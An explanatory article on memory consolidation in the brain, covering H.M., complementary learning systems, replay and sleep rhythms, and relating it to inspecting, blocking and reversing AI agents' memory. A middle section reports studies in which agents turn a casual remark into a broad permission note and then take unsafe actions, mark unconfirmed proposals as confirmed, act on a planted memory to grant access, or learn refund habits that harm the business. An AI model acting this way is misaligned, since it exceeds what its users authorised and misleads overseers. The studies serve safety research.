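# Memory Consolidation in Brains and What It Suggests for Controllable Machine Memory

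## What is memory consolidation, and what does it mean to control a machine's memory?

Memory consolidation is the process that turns a recent, fragile memory into a lasting one. In brains it takes hours to years, and part of it happens during sleep. AI developers now borrow the idea. Some AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, condense the records of their work into notes between sessions. Some experimental models use recent experience to adjust their own internal numbers. In both cases, the new memory exists for a time before it settles, and during that time people might be able to inspect what the machine is about to learn and reject it.

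### The patient H.M. and the age of memories

Much of what researchers believe about consolidation goes back to the case of Henry Molaison, who was long known in the scientific literature only as H.M. He had epilepsy so severe that he could not work. On 1 September 1953, the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, reaching 8 centimetres back from their tips. The operation probably destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each lobe, and neighbouring tissue such as the amygdala. H.M.'s seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom, as Scoville and Milner (1957) reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*.

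At an examination in April 1955, H.M. gave the date as March 1953. He had talked to another doctor just before entering the room but denied that anyone had spoken to him. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored 67 on a standard memory scale. Ten months after his family moved house, he still did not know the new address, though he remembered the old one perfectly. He could hold on to new information for only about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* He could still learn new motor skills, which is why researchers describe his loss as a loss of memory for facts and events.

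Scoville and Milner compared him with nine other patients who had undergone related operations. Memory was impaired in every patient whose surgery had damaged the hippocampus and adjoining tissue on both sides. A patient who lost the hippocampus on only one side had no lasting impairment.

H.M. also lost some memories from before his operation. He had forgotten the death of a favourite uncle three years earlier, and his memory of those three years was patchy, but his early memories seemed vivid and intact. The French psychologist Théodule Ribot had described this pattern in 1881, writing that injury tends to destroy recent memories and spare old ones. *Memory Consolidation* (Squire, Genzel and colleagues, 2015) reviews later evidence for it. In one study, researchers asked six patients with damage limited to the hippocampus about 250 news events spanning 50 years, and found that their memory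 loss extended only a few years back from the injury.

Experiments on rats allow a cleaner comparison, because the experimenter chooses when the damage occurs. *Role of adult neurogenesis in hippocampal-cortical memory consolidation* describes an experiment in which Kim and Fanselow trained rats to fear a chamber by giving them electric shocks there. Rats lost the fear if the experimenters damaged their hippocampus one day after training, but kept it if the damage came 28 days after training.

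The pattern is less secure than its fame suggests. *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything* describes a laboratory that tried many versions of the rat experiment and never found old memories reliably spared. (Kim and Fanselow had used 15 shocks, more than the laboratory's animal care committee would allow in one session, so the results are hard to compare directly.) In *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024) reviewed published cases of people whose memory loss had a definite starting date. When they sorted the results by decade, 68 per cent of cases did not fit Ribot's pattern. The cases that did fit tended to involve the hippocampus and temporal lobes. Even H.M. showed no loss for the period before his surgery in one later test, although a test that measures memory by decade could easily miss a three-year gap. Ketonis and colleagues question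 whether consolidation continues for decades, but they accept the evidence that it happens over minutes, days and weeks.

### Two processes under one name

Psychologists divide memory into encoding (forming a memory during an experience), storage and retrieval. In the brain, encoding changes the synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. When two connected cells fire close together, the synapse between them can grow stronger. The set of cells and connections that physically stores a memory is its engram, a term from a 1904 book by Richard Semon. Zaki and Cai (2024) explain in *Memory engram stability and flexibility* that many of the cells active during an experience become active again afterwards, often in sleep, and again when the animal recalls the experience.

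Two brain regions matter most here. The hippocampus records new episodes quickly. The neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, holds long-term knowledge in the strengths of the connections among its cells. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) presents a theory in which the neocortex mostly learns slowly.

The word "consolidation" covers two processes because the early evidence pointed to two very different durations. In 1900 Müller and Pilzecker proposed that newly learned material stays vulnerable for minutes, since learning something else soon afterwards disrupts it. But damage to the hippocampus could erase memories from the previous 3 to 11 years. Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022), in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, trace how researchers reconciled the two figures by supposing that there was both a fast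 process and a slow one.

The fast process is cellular consolidation, which stabilises the changed synapses. It depends at least partly on cells making new proteins. In one experiment that Zaki and Cai cite, interfering with protein production within about six hours of learning impaired later memory, but interfering after that did not. The slow process is systems consolidation, which reorganises a memory across brain regions over days to years. Kumaran and colleagues count it as complete when the brain can retrieve the memory without the hippocampus.

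The neocortex takes in some of the information at the moment of learning, and how richly its regions connect with one another changes later. Squire and colleagues therefore warn against picturing consolidation as a file moving from one folder to another. Researchers still disagree about whether memories ever stop needing the hippocampus. Moscovitch and Gilboa hold that a detailed memory of a particular event needs it for as long as the memory lasts, and that only general knowledge and gist become independent. Squire and colleagues point to five patients with damage in the area of the hippocampus who recalled events from early life in as much detail as healthy people. The patients said they truly remembered 87 per cent of these events, rather than merely knowing about them. Other patients recalled fewer details, but Squire and colleagues suspect that damage outside this area was the cause.

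According to *The Restless Engram* (Dudai, 2012), the one accepted criterion for memory consolidation is that a treatment that would have destroyed the memory early on has less and less effect as time passes. No known change in the brain is a definitive sign of consolidation, so in brains it is defined by the closing of this window of vulnerability. In an animal, the window is mainly a weakness, but the designer of a machine can decide how long it lasts and who can interfere with the memory during it.

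### Where a machine keeps information

A language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training sets. An agent built on such a model can also store information in other places, which differ considerably in how long they keep it and how much of it a person can see.

| Place | How long it lasts | How information gets in | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window: the text a model reads at one time | Until the session ends or older text drops out | Users, tools and the agent add text | Yes |
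| Memory store: text or data outside the model, which later sessions read back | Until someone, or the agent, changes or deletes it | The agent or a separate program saves an entry | Usually, if the entry is text |
| Adapter: a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model | Until a developer removes or retrains it | Training on examples | No; tests of behaviour give indirect evidence |
| Weights of the model itself | Until further training changes them | Training on examples, usually at long intervals | No; tests of behaviour give indirect evidence |

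Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose an agent designed to use most of this range. It works from its context during a task, saves what seems useful to a long-term store, and only occasionally, when it is idle, trains the core model on selected material from the store. They compare the store to the hippocampus and the core model to the neocortex.

A bigger context window does not amount to a memory, because nothing in the window automatically carries over to the next session, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. The middle rows of the table also need some qualification. Some systems save their state as arrays of numbers instead of text, which a person cannot read directly. Even readable text may be an incomplete guide to what a system will do. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, a system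 that reused its saved internal state sometimes reached a different decision from one that read the same text afresh. Adapters can also be short-lived. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates an adapter during a single task.

### What control consists of

Here, a machine's memory is controllable to the extent that a person can inspect, block, reverse, and erase changes to it. Inspecting a change means seeing what it is and where it came from. Blocking it means preventing it from ever taking lasting effect. Reversing a change that has already taken effect means returning the system to its earlier state. Erasing a change means deleting what the system stored, including anything the system later derived from it.

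Reversing a change to a machine's memory does not necessarily erase the information that was added. A developer who restores yesterday's memory has reversed today's change, but a copy of today's entry may survive in a backup or a summary. Reversing a change can also conflict with erasing information, since restoring an old version may bring back something that a user has since asked the company to delete.

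Lin and colleagues arrive at a similar list from computer security. They require authorisation for every write, visible provenance (a record of where an entry came from), the ability to roll back changes, and verified forgetting. They also require that each user's memories reach only the people entitled to them. This fifth requirement has no direct counterpart among the four properties, though a real system would need it.

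Research on agents has paid these abilities little attention. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the stages of memory they address. Of these, 269 address retrieval, 200 writing, 87 checking an entry before it becomes active, 66 forgetting, and 27 rollback.

### One mistake in four places

Suppose a shop uses an agent to deal with its customers. A customer's lamp arrives broken, and the agent asks whether they would like a replacement or a refund. The customer answers that a refund is fine and that there is no need to keep asking. They mean only the lamp, but the agent concludes that they have approved automatic refunds for anything that goes wrong in future.

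While the session lasts, the context window contains both the mistaken conclusion and the remark that caused it. A supervisor who reads the transcript can compare the two and correct the agent immediately. If the agent has saved nothing, even an uncorrected mistake disappears when the session ends.

Suppose the agent then saves the note "Customer has approved automatic refunds" to its memory store. The note is short and readable, but it doesn't mention the lamp. When the customer's next order, a birthday present, runs two days late, the agent cancels it and refunds the customer.

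Experiments suggest that agents do make this sort of mistake. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), researchers gave agents minor coding jobs, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user pushed back with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note about its permissions. The researchers then gave agents high-stakes tasks where they would find a reason to check with the user first if they looked around. With two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the agents' own notes affected the rate of unsafe actions more than raw transcripts of the same conversations did, in all eight comparisons. So condensing a conversation into a note seems to cause some of the harm by itself.

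Two other works also suggest this. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports that the agents it examined marked as confirmed 86 to 100 per cent of the stored proposals that a user had never acknowledged. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gives an example in which someone planted a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion. A memory product rewrote this as a statement that Alice had administrator clearance, and an agent then granted access based on that statement.

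The shop could still control the note. It could set a rule to hold the note back until someone approves it, and it could delete the note later in seconds. But a reviewer who sees only the note has no reason to object, because it looks like an ordinary customer preference. To catch the error, the reviewer needs the raw episode, the unedited record of what the customer wrote.

Next, the developers train an adapter on the month's best-rated conversations, including several in which the agent paid out without asking. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a service agent that learns a similar habit from its stored experience. It offers refunds to people who never requested one, because past refunds were associated with good ratings. They also gave seven leading models of that year invented records of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more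 than 60 per cent of the tests, top models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had scored well before, to the detriment of the customer or the business. The refund agent learned from text in its context, but an adapter could learn the same habit and leave no text to read. The habit may also spread, because an adapter affects everyone the agent serves, while a note belongs to one customer's file. The developers can look for the habit by running test conversations, and they can remove the adapter, but they would also lose anything useful it had learned.

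If they train the same conversations into the model's weights, there is no separate part to remove. They can restore a copy of the model saved before the training, but they lose everything it has learned since. They would rather trace the refund habit to the update that caused it and undo only that update. None of the methods Ding and colleagues surveyed for storing memory in parameters could do this.

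None of these repairs brings back the birthday present. Ding and colleagues count undoing an outside effect, such as a payment, as a separate kind of rollback, and it is even rarer than restoring the memory. If a customer asks the shop to delete everything about the lamp, the shop would have to change the transcript, the note, the adapter and perhaps the model. Deleting the transcript would also remove the only record that shows how the mistake began.

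## Why does the brain learn at two speeds?

The shop's developers face another problem if they train new conversations into the model's weights. Those weights hold everything else the model can do, so changing them to handle refunds can damage its other abilities. Neural networks have always had this weakness when trained on one thing after another. The best-known explanation of why the brain has both a hippocampus and a neocortex starts from the same weakness.

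### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on something new destroys what it learned earlier. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it with arithmetic in 1989, in an experiment that French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on 17 sums that add one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 sums that add two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent within ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

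People forget too, but much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to answer nonsense syllables such as "dax" with adjectives such as "regal", and then learned a new adjective for each syllable. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, compared these results with those of a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task. The volunteers could still recall more than half of the first list once they had stopped improving on the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

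The trouble is that the network stores everything in one shared set of weights. A single unit with three inputs is enough to show the effect. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The weights start at zero. Input A is (1, 1, 0), and its correct answer is 1. Input B is (0, 1, 1), and its correct answer is 0. When the unit makes an error, the training rule adjusts the weights of the active inputs by equal amounts until the error is gone.

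| Training so far | Weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A and B in alternation, many times | (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 | 0 |

After learning A, the unit outputs 0.5 for B, because both inputs use the second weight. Training on B corrects this by lowering the second and third weights by 0.25 each. Lowering the shared second weight also reduces the output for A to 0.75. Training on A and then B again shrinks the shortfall in A from 1/4 to 1/16, and another round shrinks it to 1/64. Alternating therefore approaches weights that give the correct output for both inputs. Smaller steps alone would not be enough, because training only on B ends at the weights in the third row whatever the step size.

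The damage depends on whether A and B share weights and whether the unit already gets B right after learning A. If B were (0, 0, 1), it would share no weight with A, so learning it would not change the unit's answer to A. If the correct answer to B were 0.5, the unit would already get B right, and no weight would need to change.

Many early remedies worked by reducing the overlap. French proposed one that boosts the most active units inside the network and damps the rest, so that each item uses only a few of them. This reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many items to learn. But McClelland and colleagues point out that a network needs overlap to apply what it has learned about robins to sparrows.

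Some networks that seemed to have forgotten their earlier training could relearn it very quickly, so they may have kept part of it, although later work found cases where more had been lost. Animals may also suffer catastrophic forgetting. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. The second switch took them as long as the first, as if the original training had left nothing behind. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them rapidly. Since rats have both a hippocampus and a neocortex, having both evidently doesn't protect every kind of learning.

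### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues asked whether catastrophic forgetting could explain the layout of the brain. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the neocortex resembles a network with shared weights, which is good at extracting what many experiences have in common but has to learn slowly. The hippocampus quickly stores a single episode, using its own connections. It later reactivates the episode, including during sleep, and each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. These reactivations are mixed with older material, much as the training in the last row of the table mixes A with B. McClelland and colleagues call this interleaved learning.

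McClelland and colleagues demonstrated the benefit with a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. They trained it on all the facts mixed together, and each fact changed its weights slightly. After 200 passes through the facts, the network's internal patterns distinguished plants from animals. After 500, they also distinguished trees from flowers and birds from fish. When the researchers then added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is, it correctly assigned the sparrow the other properties that robins and canaries share.

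They then taught the network about the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned the new facts quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent even plants, as swimmers that could not fly. Mixing the penguin in with the old facts made learning much slower but did hardly any damage to what the network had already learned.

There are two reasons why such learning has to be slow. One is that a single experience is only a sample of what the world is like. McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with a simple rule for changing the connection between two cells:

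Δw = ε(a₁a₂ − w)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activities of the two cells, w is the strength of their connection, and ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If ε is 1, each experience overwrites the last, and the connection reflects only the most recent event. If ε is small, the connection tracks a running average over many events. In one model of how vision develops, the regularities were so faint that it took about 8,000 input patterns to work out which way the weights should move. The learning rate also needs to be small because the best change to one weight depends on all the others, so large changes made together tend to undo one another.

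This also explains why old memories are sketchy. While the neocortex slowly learns an episode, the trace in the hippocampus decays. The neocortex still learns what the episode shares with many others, because those features also occur in earlier or later episodes. Details unique to the episode may fade before the neocortex has learned them.

McClelland and colleagues tested the theory by simulating Kim and Fanselow's experiment on rats that feared a chamber. Every simulated day, their network rehearsed 20 background associations and one new association that represented the shocks. Its progress on the new association closely matched how much fear the rats retained after surgery at different delays. However, the researchers had adjusted the learning rate to fit the rats' results, and they modeled only the training examples that the hippocampus would supply, not the hippocampus itself. The simulation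 therefore shows only that gradual learning in the neocortex could produce this pattern.

The theory must also explain where the old material in the mixture comes from, which Kumaran and colleagues list as unresolved. The hippocampus might replay other recent episodes alongside the new one, or the neocortex might generate activity typical of what it has already learned.

Even so, the basic remedy works in machines. In *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*, Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reproduce handwritten digits, two at a time, and used a separate program to judge whether it could still produce all ten recognisably. The network scored 68 per cent when it learned the pairs in sequence and 96 per cent when it learned all ten digits together. They then added a second network, which stored compressed versions of some earlier images and fed them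 back during later training. This raised the score for learning in sequence to 90 per cent.

### How the hippocampus keeps episodes apart

A fast store would also suffer from interference if it recorded similar episodes in similar patterns of cells. The hippocampus seems to reduce this problem through pattern separation, which turns similar inputs into less similar stored patterns. Much of this separation happens in a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus. In rodents, about 200,000 cells at the entrance to the hippocampus send signals to about a million cells in the dentate gyrus. An experience activates perhaps 7 to 10 per cent of the cells at the entrance but only 0.5 to 1 per cent of those in the dentate gyrus, because each dentate gyrus cell responds only to a particular combination of inputs.

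Kumaran and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network of five input cells and ten output cells. Suppose each output cell responds to a different one of the ten possible pairs of inputs. One experience activates inputs 1, 2 and 3, and another activates inputs 2, 3 and 4, so they share two of their three inputs. The first activates the output cells for pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, and the second activates those for 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4, so they share only one of their three output cells.

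A stored episode is useful only if a fragment of it can bring back the rest, a process called pattern completion. The dentate gyrus selects a set of cells in a neighbouring region, CA3, where cells connect with one another. During the episode, the connections among the selected cells strengthen, so activity in some of them can later reactivate the others. Someone who once met a lion at a watering hole will remember the lion on seeing the watering hole again.

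CA3 appears to contribute to both separation and completion. In the model that Kumaran and colleagues favour, an input that closely resembles a stored episode pulls activity towards that episode, while a less similar one leads to a new memory. How similar an input must be to trigger completion may vary across the hippocampus. Jun and colleagues instead assign completion to the part of their model that represents the neocortex. That part repaired partly hidden digits better than the part that represents the hippocampus.

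If the hippocampus keeps episodes apart, it is harder to explain how it helps people connect them quickly. People who learn that A goes with B, and that B goes with C, can often work out within the same session that A and C are related. The 1995 theory left this kind of generalisation to the slow neocortex. In their 2016 update, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus stores the two pairs separately but feeds what it retrieves back in as a new cue. A and C then activate the records AB and BC, which both activate B, and the link appears during recall. Other researchers think that the hippocampus merges the overlapping pairs when it first stores them. Experiments have not yet settled which explanation is right, and both processes may occur.

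### When new facts fit old knowledge

The 1995 theory implied that moving a memory into the neocortex must take a long time. In 2007 Tse and colleagues reported that rats could make this transfer within two days. As Kumaran and colleagues describe the experiment, the rats first spent several weeks learning that each of six flavours signalled food at a different place in an arena. They could then learn two new pairings of flavour and place from a single exposure to each. When the experimenters removed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairings. Rats that met new pairings in an unfamiliar arena did not learn them rapidly.

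Psychologists call an organised body of existing knowledge, like the rats' knowledge of the arena, a schema. In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, McClelland (2013) returned to the network of plants and animals to see whether a schema could explain the speed of learning. He taught it about either a new bird that could fly or a new bird that could swim but not fly. The network learned about the flying bird quickly and without harm to its other knowledge. It learned about the swimming bird slowly, and only interleaved training prevented catastrophic forgetting. The learning rate was the same, but the information that fitted the schema produced much larger changes in the weights.

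The penguin contradicted what the network had learned about birds, so it made the original theory look stricter than it needed to be. Kumaran and colleagues now say that how fast the neocortex learns depends on what it has already learned. A later study by Tse and colleagues supports this. Eighty minutes after rats encountered new pairings, genes associated with changes at synapses were more active in the neocortex if the rats had been in the familiar arena than if they had been in a new one.

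Fast consolidation still seems to begin in the hippocampus. Rats barely learned the new pairings if experimenters damaged their hippocampus just beforehand, and even a few minutes with an intact hippocampus might allow many replays. Some studies found that people with extensive hippocampal damage could quickly learn the name of an unfamiliar object by working out which object the name must refer to, but other researchers have struggled to replicate this. Information can also fit a schema without being true, and nothing in McClelland's network would have slowed the learning of a false statement that agreed with the rest of its knowledge.

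In the 2016 update, Kumaran and colleagues also proposed that the hippocampus can replay rare but important events more often, so that they influence the neocortex more than their frequency alone would allow. They imagine a child who has met many friendly dogs and then meets a vicious one. If the hippocampus replayed every encounter equally, the vicious dog would have little influence on the neocortex. The researchers add that this process could go wrong in post-traumatic stress disorder, where repeated reactivation may allow one terrible experience to dominate.

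### Do detailed memories ever leave the hippocampus?

According to the standard theory of systems consolidation, memories, including those of particular events, eventually become independent of the hippocampus. The main evidence is that damage to the hippocampus tends to spare older memories. In one study that McClelland and colleagues rely on, monkeys learned, at various times over about 15 weeks, which object in each of 100 pairs earned a reward. Surgeons then removed the hippocampus and some of the surrounding tissue. The monkeys did badly on the pairs they had learned in the few weeks before surgery but about as well as healthy monkeys on older ones.

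McClelland and colleagues attach particular importance to the fact that the operated animals did better on old material than on new, because something must have strengthened the memory in the neocortex after the learning was over. If each experience simply created a short-lived memory in the hippocampus and a lasting one in the neocortex, with nothing passing between them, animals without a hippocampus should do no better on old material than on new.

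In 1997, Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed a rival account, multiple trace theory, in which the hippocampus stores another trace of an event each time a person recalls it. Old memories have accumulated many traces, so partial hippocampal damage often spares them, but complete damage should destroy detailed memories of every age. Trace transformation theory, a later development, emphasizes changes in the memories more. The neocortex acquires a version that preserves the gist, while the detailed version, if it survives, still depends on the hippocampus.

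Several findings favour this side. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) note in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that a growing number of experiments have found memories that never become independent of the hippocampus. In some studies, damage to the hippocampus affects old and recent memories equally. There is also some evidence that memories change in form. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats searched a pool of water for a platform. Early on, their searches seemed to follow individual past episodes, but 28 days after training they reflected the general pattern across episodes. This fits trace transformation theory well, but complementary learning systems theory predicts it too. The experiment also doesn't show where the surviving details are stored.

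Much of the disagreement is about what the tests can detect. A rat that freezes in a chamber 28 days after being shocked there may remember the shocks, or it may have only a general sense that such places are dangerous. Under both theories, the second kind of memory can survive without the hippocampus. The monkeys' choices between objects are open to the same doubt. Larger injuries tend to cause memory loss that reaches further back, as multiple trace theory predicts because fewer traces would survive, but this does not decide the question either. Squire and colleagues' five patients with normally detailed early memories are stronger evidence for the standard theory, although other patients recalled less.

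McClelland and colleagues proposed that whether the neocortex learns a detail of an experience depends on replay. They imagine someone who watched the first moon landing on television at a grandfather's seventieth birthday party. If later reactivations contain only the landing, the neocortex will learn what Neil Armstrong said and nothing about the party. It can eventually learn about the party too if reactivations regularly include it. On this view, the neocortex can learn any kind of detail, but many details will never reach it.

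### Why transferring everything would be a mistake

None of these theories specifies which memories ought to move. Sun and colleagues approach the question mathematically, with a model that has three parts. The teacher stands for the environment. It produces examples, each consisting of an input x, which is a list of numbers, and an output y:

y = w̄ · x + noise

The weights w̄ are fixed, and they represent whatever is regular in the world. The student stands for the neocortex. It starts with weights w of zero and predicts that the output will be w · x. The notebook stands for the hippocampus. It stores each example at once and later replays examples at random. After each batch of replays, the student adjusts its weights to reduce its errors:

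Δw = η × the sum of (y − w · x)x over the replayed examples

Here η is the learning rate. This is essentially the rule that the three-input unit followed earlier.

Sun and colleagues measure the student's average squared error on the stored examples (memory error) and on new examples from the same teacher (generalisation error). More replay always reduces memory error. But the stored outputs include noise, and a student that reproduces them perfectly has learned the noise along with the regularity, which is called overfitting.

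A student with only one weight shows how stopping early can reduce error. Suppose the true weight is 1, the student starts from 0, and noise makes its single stored example suggest either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chance. If the student replays the example until it fits perfectly, it ends up 0.5 away from the truth, a squared error of 0.25. If it stops four-fifths of the way there, it ends up at 1.2 or 0.4, and its average squared error is 0.20. If the noise is eight times larger, the example suggests 5 or −3. Fitting it perfectly then gives a squared error of 16, whereas a student that had learned nothing would have an error of 1.

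The full simulations, with 100 inputs and 100 stored examples, behave similarly. With no noise, replay keeps improving both memory and generalisation. When the signal is four times as strong as the noise, generalisation improves at first and then gets worse. When the noise is twenty times as strong as the signal, even a little consolidation can do harm. Earlier models did not show this because their training examples were perfectly reliable, like the facts about robins. The noise does not have to be random. A relationship that is too complex for the student, or that depends on something the student cannot observe, has the same effect.

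Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this improves generalisation. The notebook keeps the full record, so nothing is lost when the transfer stops. They also found that the student and notebook together outperformed either one alone. Without the notebook, the student trains on each example only once. The notebook generalises badly by itself because a new situation is rarely close to any stored one. The advantage of combining them was greatest when experience was limited and the world was fairly predictable.

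Such a system needs a rule for when to stop training the student. One option is to keep some stored examples out of the training and stop when the student's errors on them begin to rise. Sun and colleagues show that this works in the model, but they would be surprised if the brain set aside memories for this. The brain may use a cruder guide, such as how often something occurs. In their theory, frequent misinformation should consolidate less than a rare remark from a wise source, but a brain that relied on frequency would consolidate the misinformation more.

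The model could reconcile the two sides of the dispute over the hippocampus. When Sun and colleagues removed the notebook, older predictable memories survived better than newer ones, as the standard theory predicts. Unpredictable memories suffered at every age, as multiple trace theory predicts after complete damage to the hippocampus. In the model, consolidation depends on predictability, and even a detailed memory can be predictable. Paris being the capital of France is an arbitrary detail, but it is perfectly reliable, so it should consolidate. If a girl's father happens to wear a shirt that matches the strawberries they pick at a lake one day, her memory of that coincidence should stay in the hippocampus, even if it lasts all her life.

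This reconciliation is still a hypothesis. Nobody yet knows how to measure how predictable an ordinary experience is, or how predictable the tasks in past experiments were, so Sun and colleagues had to make assumptions about which results their theory explains. A proper test would vary the predictability of what people or animals learn and check whether the unpredictable memories keep depending on the hippocampus.

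## What does sleep do to memories?

In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus must reactivate recent episodes many times, and sleep provides hours for this. Sleepers alternate between rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and non-REM sleep. The deepest non-REM sleep, called slow-wave sleep, occurs mostly early in the night, while REM sleep dominates towards morning (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*). Active systems consolidation, the leading account of how sleep consolidates memories, is mainly about non-REM sleep.

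### Three nested rhythms

During non-REM sleep, large groups of brain cells fire in rhythm. In the theory of active systems consolidation, three of these rhythms play a role. Researchers define their frequency ranges slightly differently, and the ranges below come from *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep* (Coon, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026).

| Rhythm | Waves per second | Where it arises | What happens |
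|---|---|---|---|
| Slow oscillation | About 0.5 to 1.25 | Neocortex, especially the front | Cells alternate together between silence and activity |
| Sleep spindle | 11 to 16 | Thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the neocortex | A short burst of waves grows and then fades |
| Sharp-wave ripple | Often 80 to 200 in people | Hippocampus | Many cells fire in a burst lasting around a tenth of a second |

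A slow oscillation starts with a down state, in which cells across much of the neocortex fall silent. In the up state that follows, they become active again and respond more readily to signals. The up state prompts the thalamus to produce a spindle, which spreads back through the neocortex. Ripples in the hippocampus tend to occur in the troughs of the spindle. At 14 waves per second, each spindle wave lasts about 70 milliseconds, so one trough has room for three or four waves of a ripple at 100 waves per second.

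According to the theory, replay happens during the ripples. Cells that were active together during an experience fire together again, usually much faster than the first time. This activity reaches the neocortex during the up state, when cells there are most receptive, and the spindle makes their synapses easier to change. *Bayesian meta-analysis reveals the mechanistic role of slow oscillation-spindle coupling* (Ng, Noh and Spencer, 2025) cites an experiment in which spindles boosted calcium activity, which helps synapses change, only if they occurred near the peak of an up state.

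Electrodes on the scalp can detect slow oscillations and spindles, but ripples occur too deep in the brain for them to pick up. The best human evidence therefore comes from people with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the brain to find where seizures start. Recordings from these patients confirm that the three rhythms nest in non-REM sleep, according to *Neural reactivation during human sleep*. *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation* compares brain activity patterns for items that patients saw before a rest period with those for items they saw only afterwards. The patterns for the earlier items appeared more often during the rest period. In non-REM sleep, these patterns were stronger during ripples than just before or after them, but there was no such difference while patients were awake.

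### How researchers discovered replay

A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. Wilson and McNaughton (1994), in *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, recorded many of these cells at once in three rats, during spatial tasks and during the slow-wave sleep before and after. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* reports that they monitored 50 to 100 place cells per session while the rats foraged on a raised circular platform.

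Cells that fired in overlapping places on the platform fired together during the task. In the sleep that followed, they were more likely to fire together than in the sleep before. Cells that had been silent during the task, or whose places did not overlap, showed no increase. Wilson and McNaughton found that the effect faded gradually over each sleep session.

The earlier sleep serves as a control, because some cells might always fire together, whatever the rat has been doing. The experiment showed that groups of cells became active together again, but not that they fired in the same order as during the experience. *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* points out that researchers have defined reactivation in several ways, and that many now use "replay" only for cells that fire in their original sequence. Later recordings found such sequences in both non-REM and REM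 sleep.

Replay could still be a by-product of learning that does nothing for memory. If an experience strengthens the synapses between two cells, that alone may make them fire together later. Counting ripples doesn't rule this out. Ramadan, Eschenko and Sara (2009), in *Hippocampal Sharp Wave/Ripples during Sleep for Consolidation of Associative Memory*, trained rats to find food in three fixed locations and recorded their brain activity for two hours after each daily session. Ripples became more frequent as the rats improved. But after the early sessions, ripples also became more frequent in rats that received food at random and had no locations to learn.

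### Disrupting and strengthening the rhythms

Researchers had to interfere with ripples to show that they help memory. In *Disruption of Ripple-Associated Hippocampal Activity During Rest Impairs Spatial Learning*, Ego-Stengel and Wilson (2009) trained rats every day on two identical navigation tasks, each followed by an hour's rest. During the rest after one task, they electrically stimulated nerve fibres leading into the hippocampus whenever a ripple occurred, which disrupted the activity of its cells. The rats learned that task significantly more slowly than the other. Each rat served as its own comparison, and the stimulation did not alter the pattern of sleep and waking, so lost sleep does not explain the difference.

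Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2009 with separate groups of rats. The rats had to learn which three arms of an eight-arm maze held food. In one group, the researchers used electrical pulses to suppress ripples after training, and those rats did worse. A control group, which received the same kind of pulses slightly later so that they missed the ripples, learned normally.

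In the opposite experiment, described in Inserm's *Enhanced hippocampal-cortical coupling improves memory* (2016), Nicolas Maingret, Michaël Zugaro and colleagues let rats explore a room containing two identical objects. The next day they moved one object and checked whether the rats noticed. Rats that had spent 20 minutes in the room passed the test, and rats that had spent only three minutes failed. The researchers then gave other rats three minutes in the room, and during the sleep that followed they stimulated the neocortex as soon as they detected a ripple. The stimulation triggered a slow wave and a spindle, and these rats passed the test.

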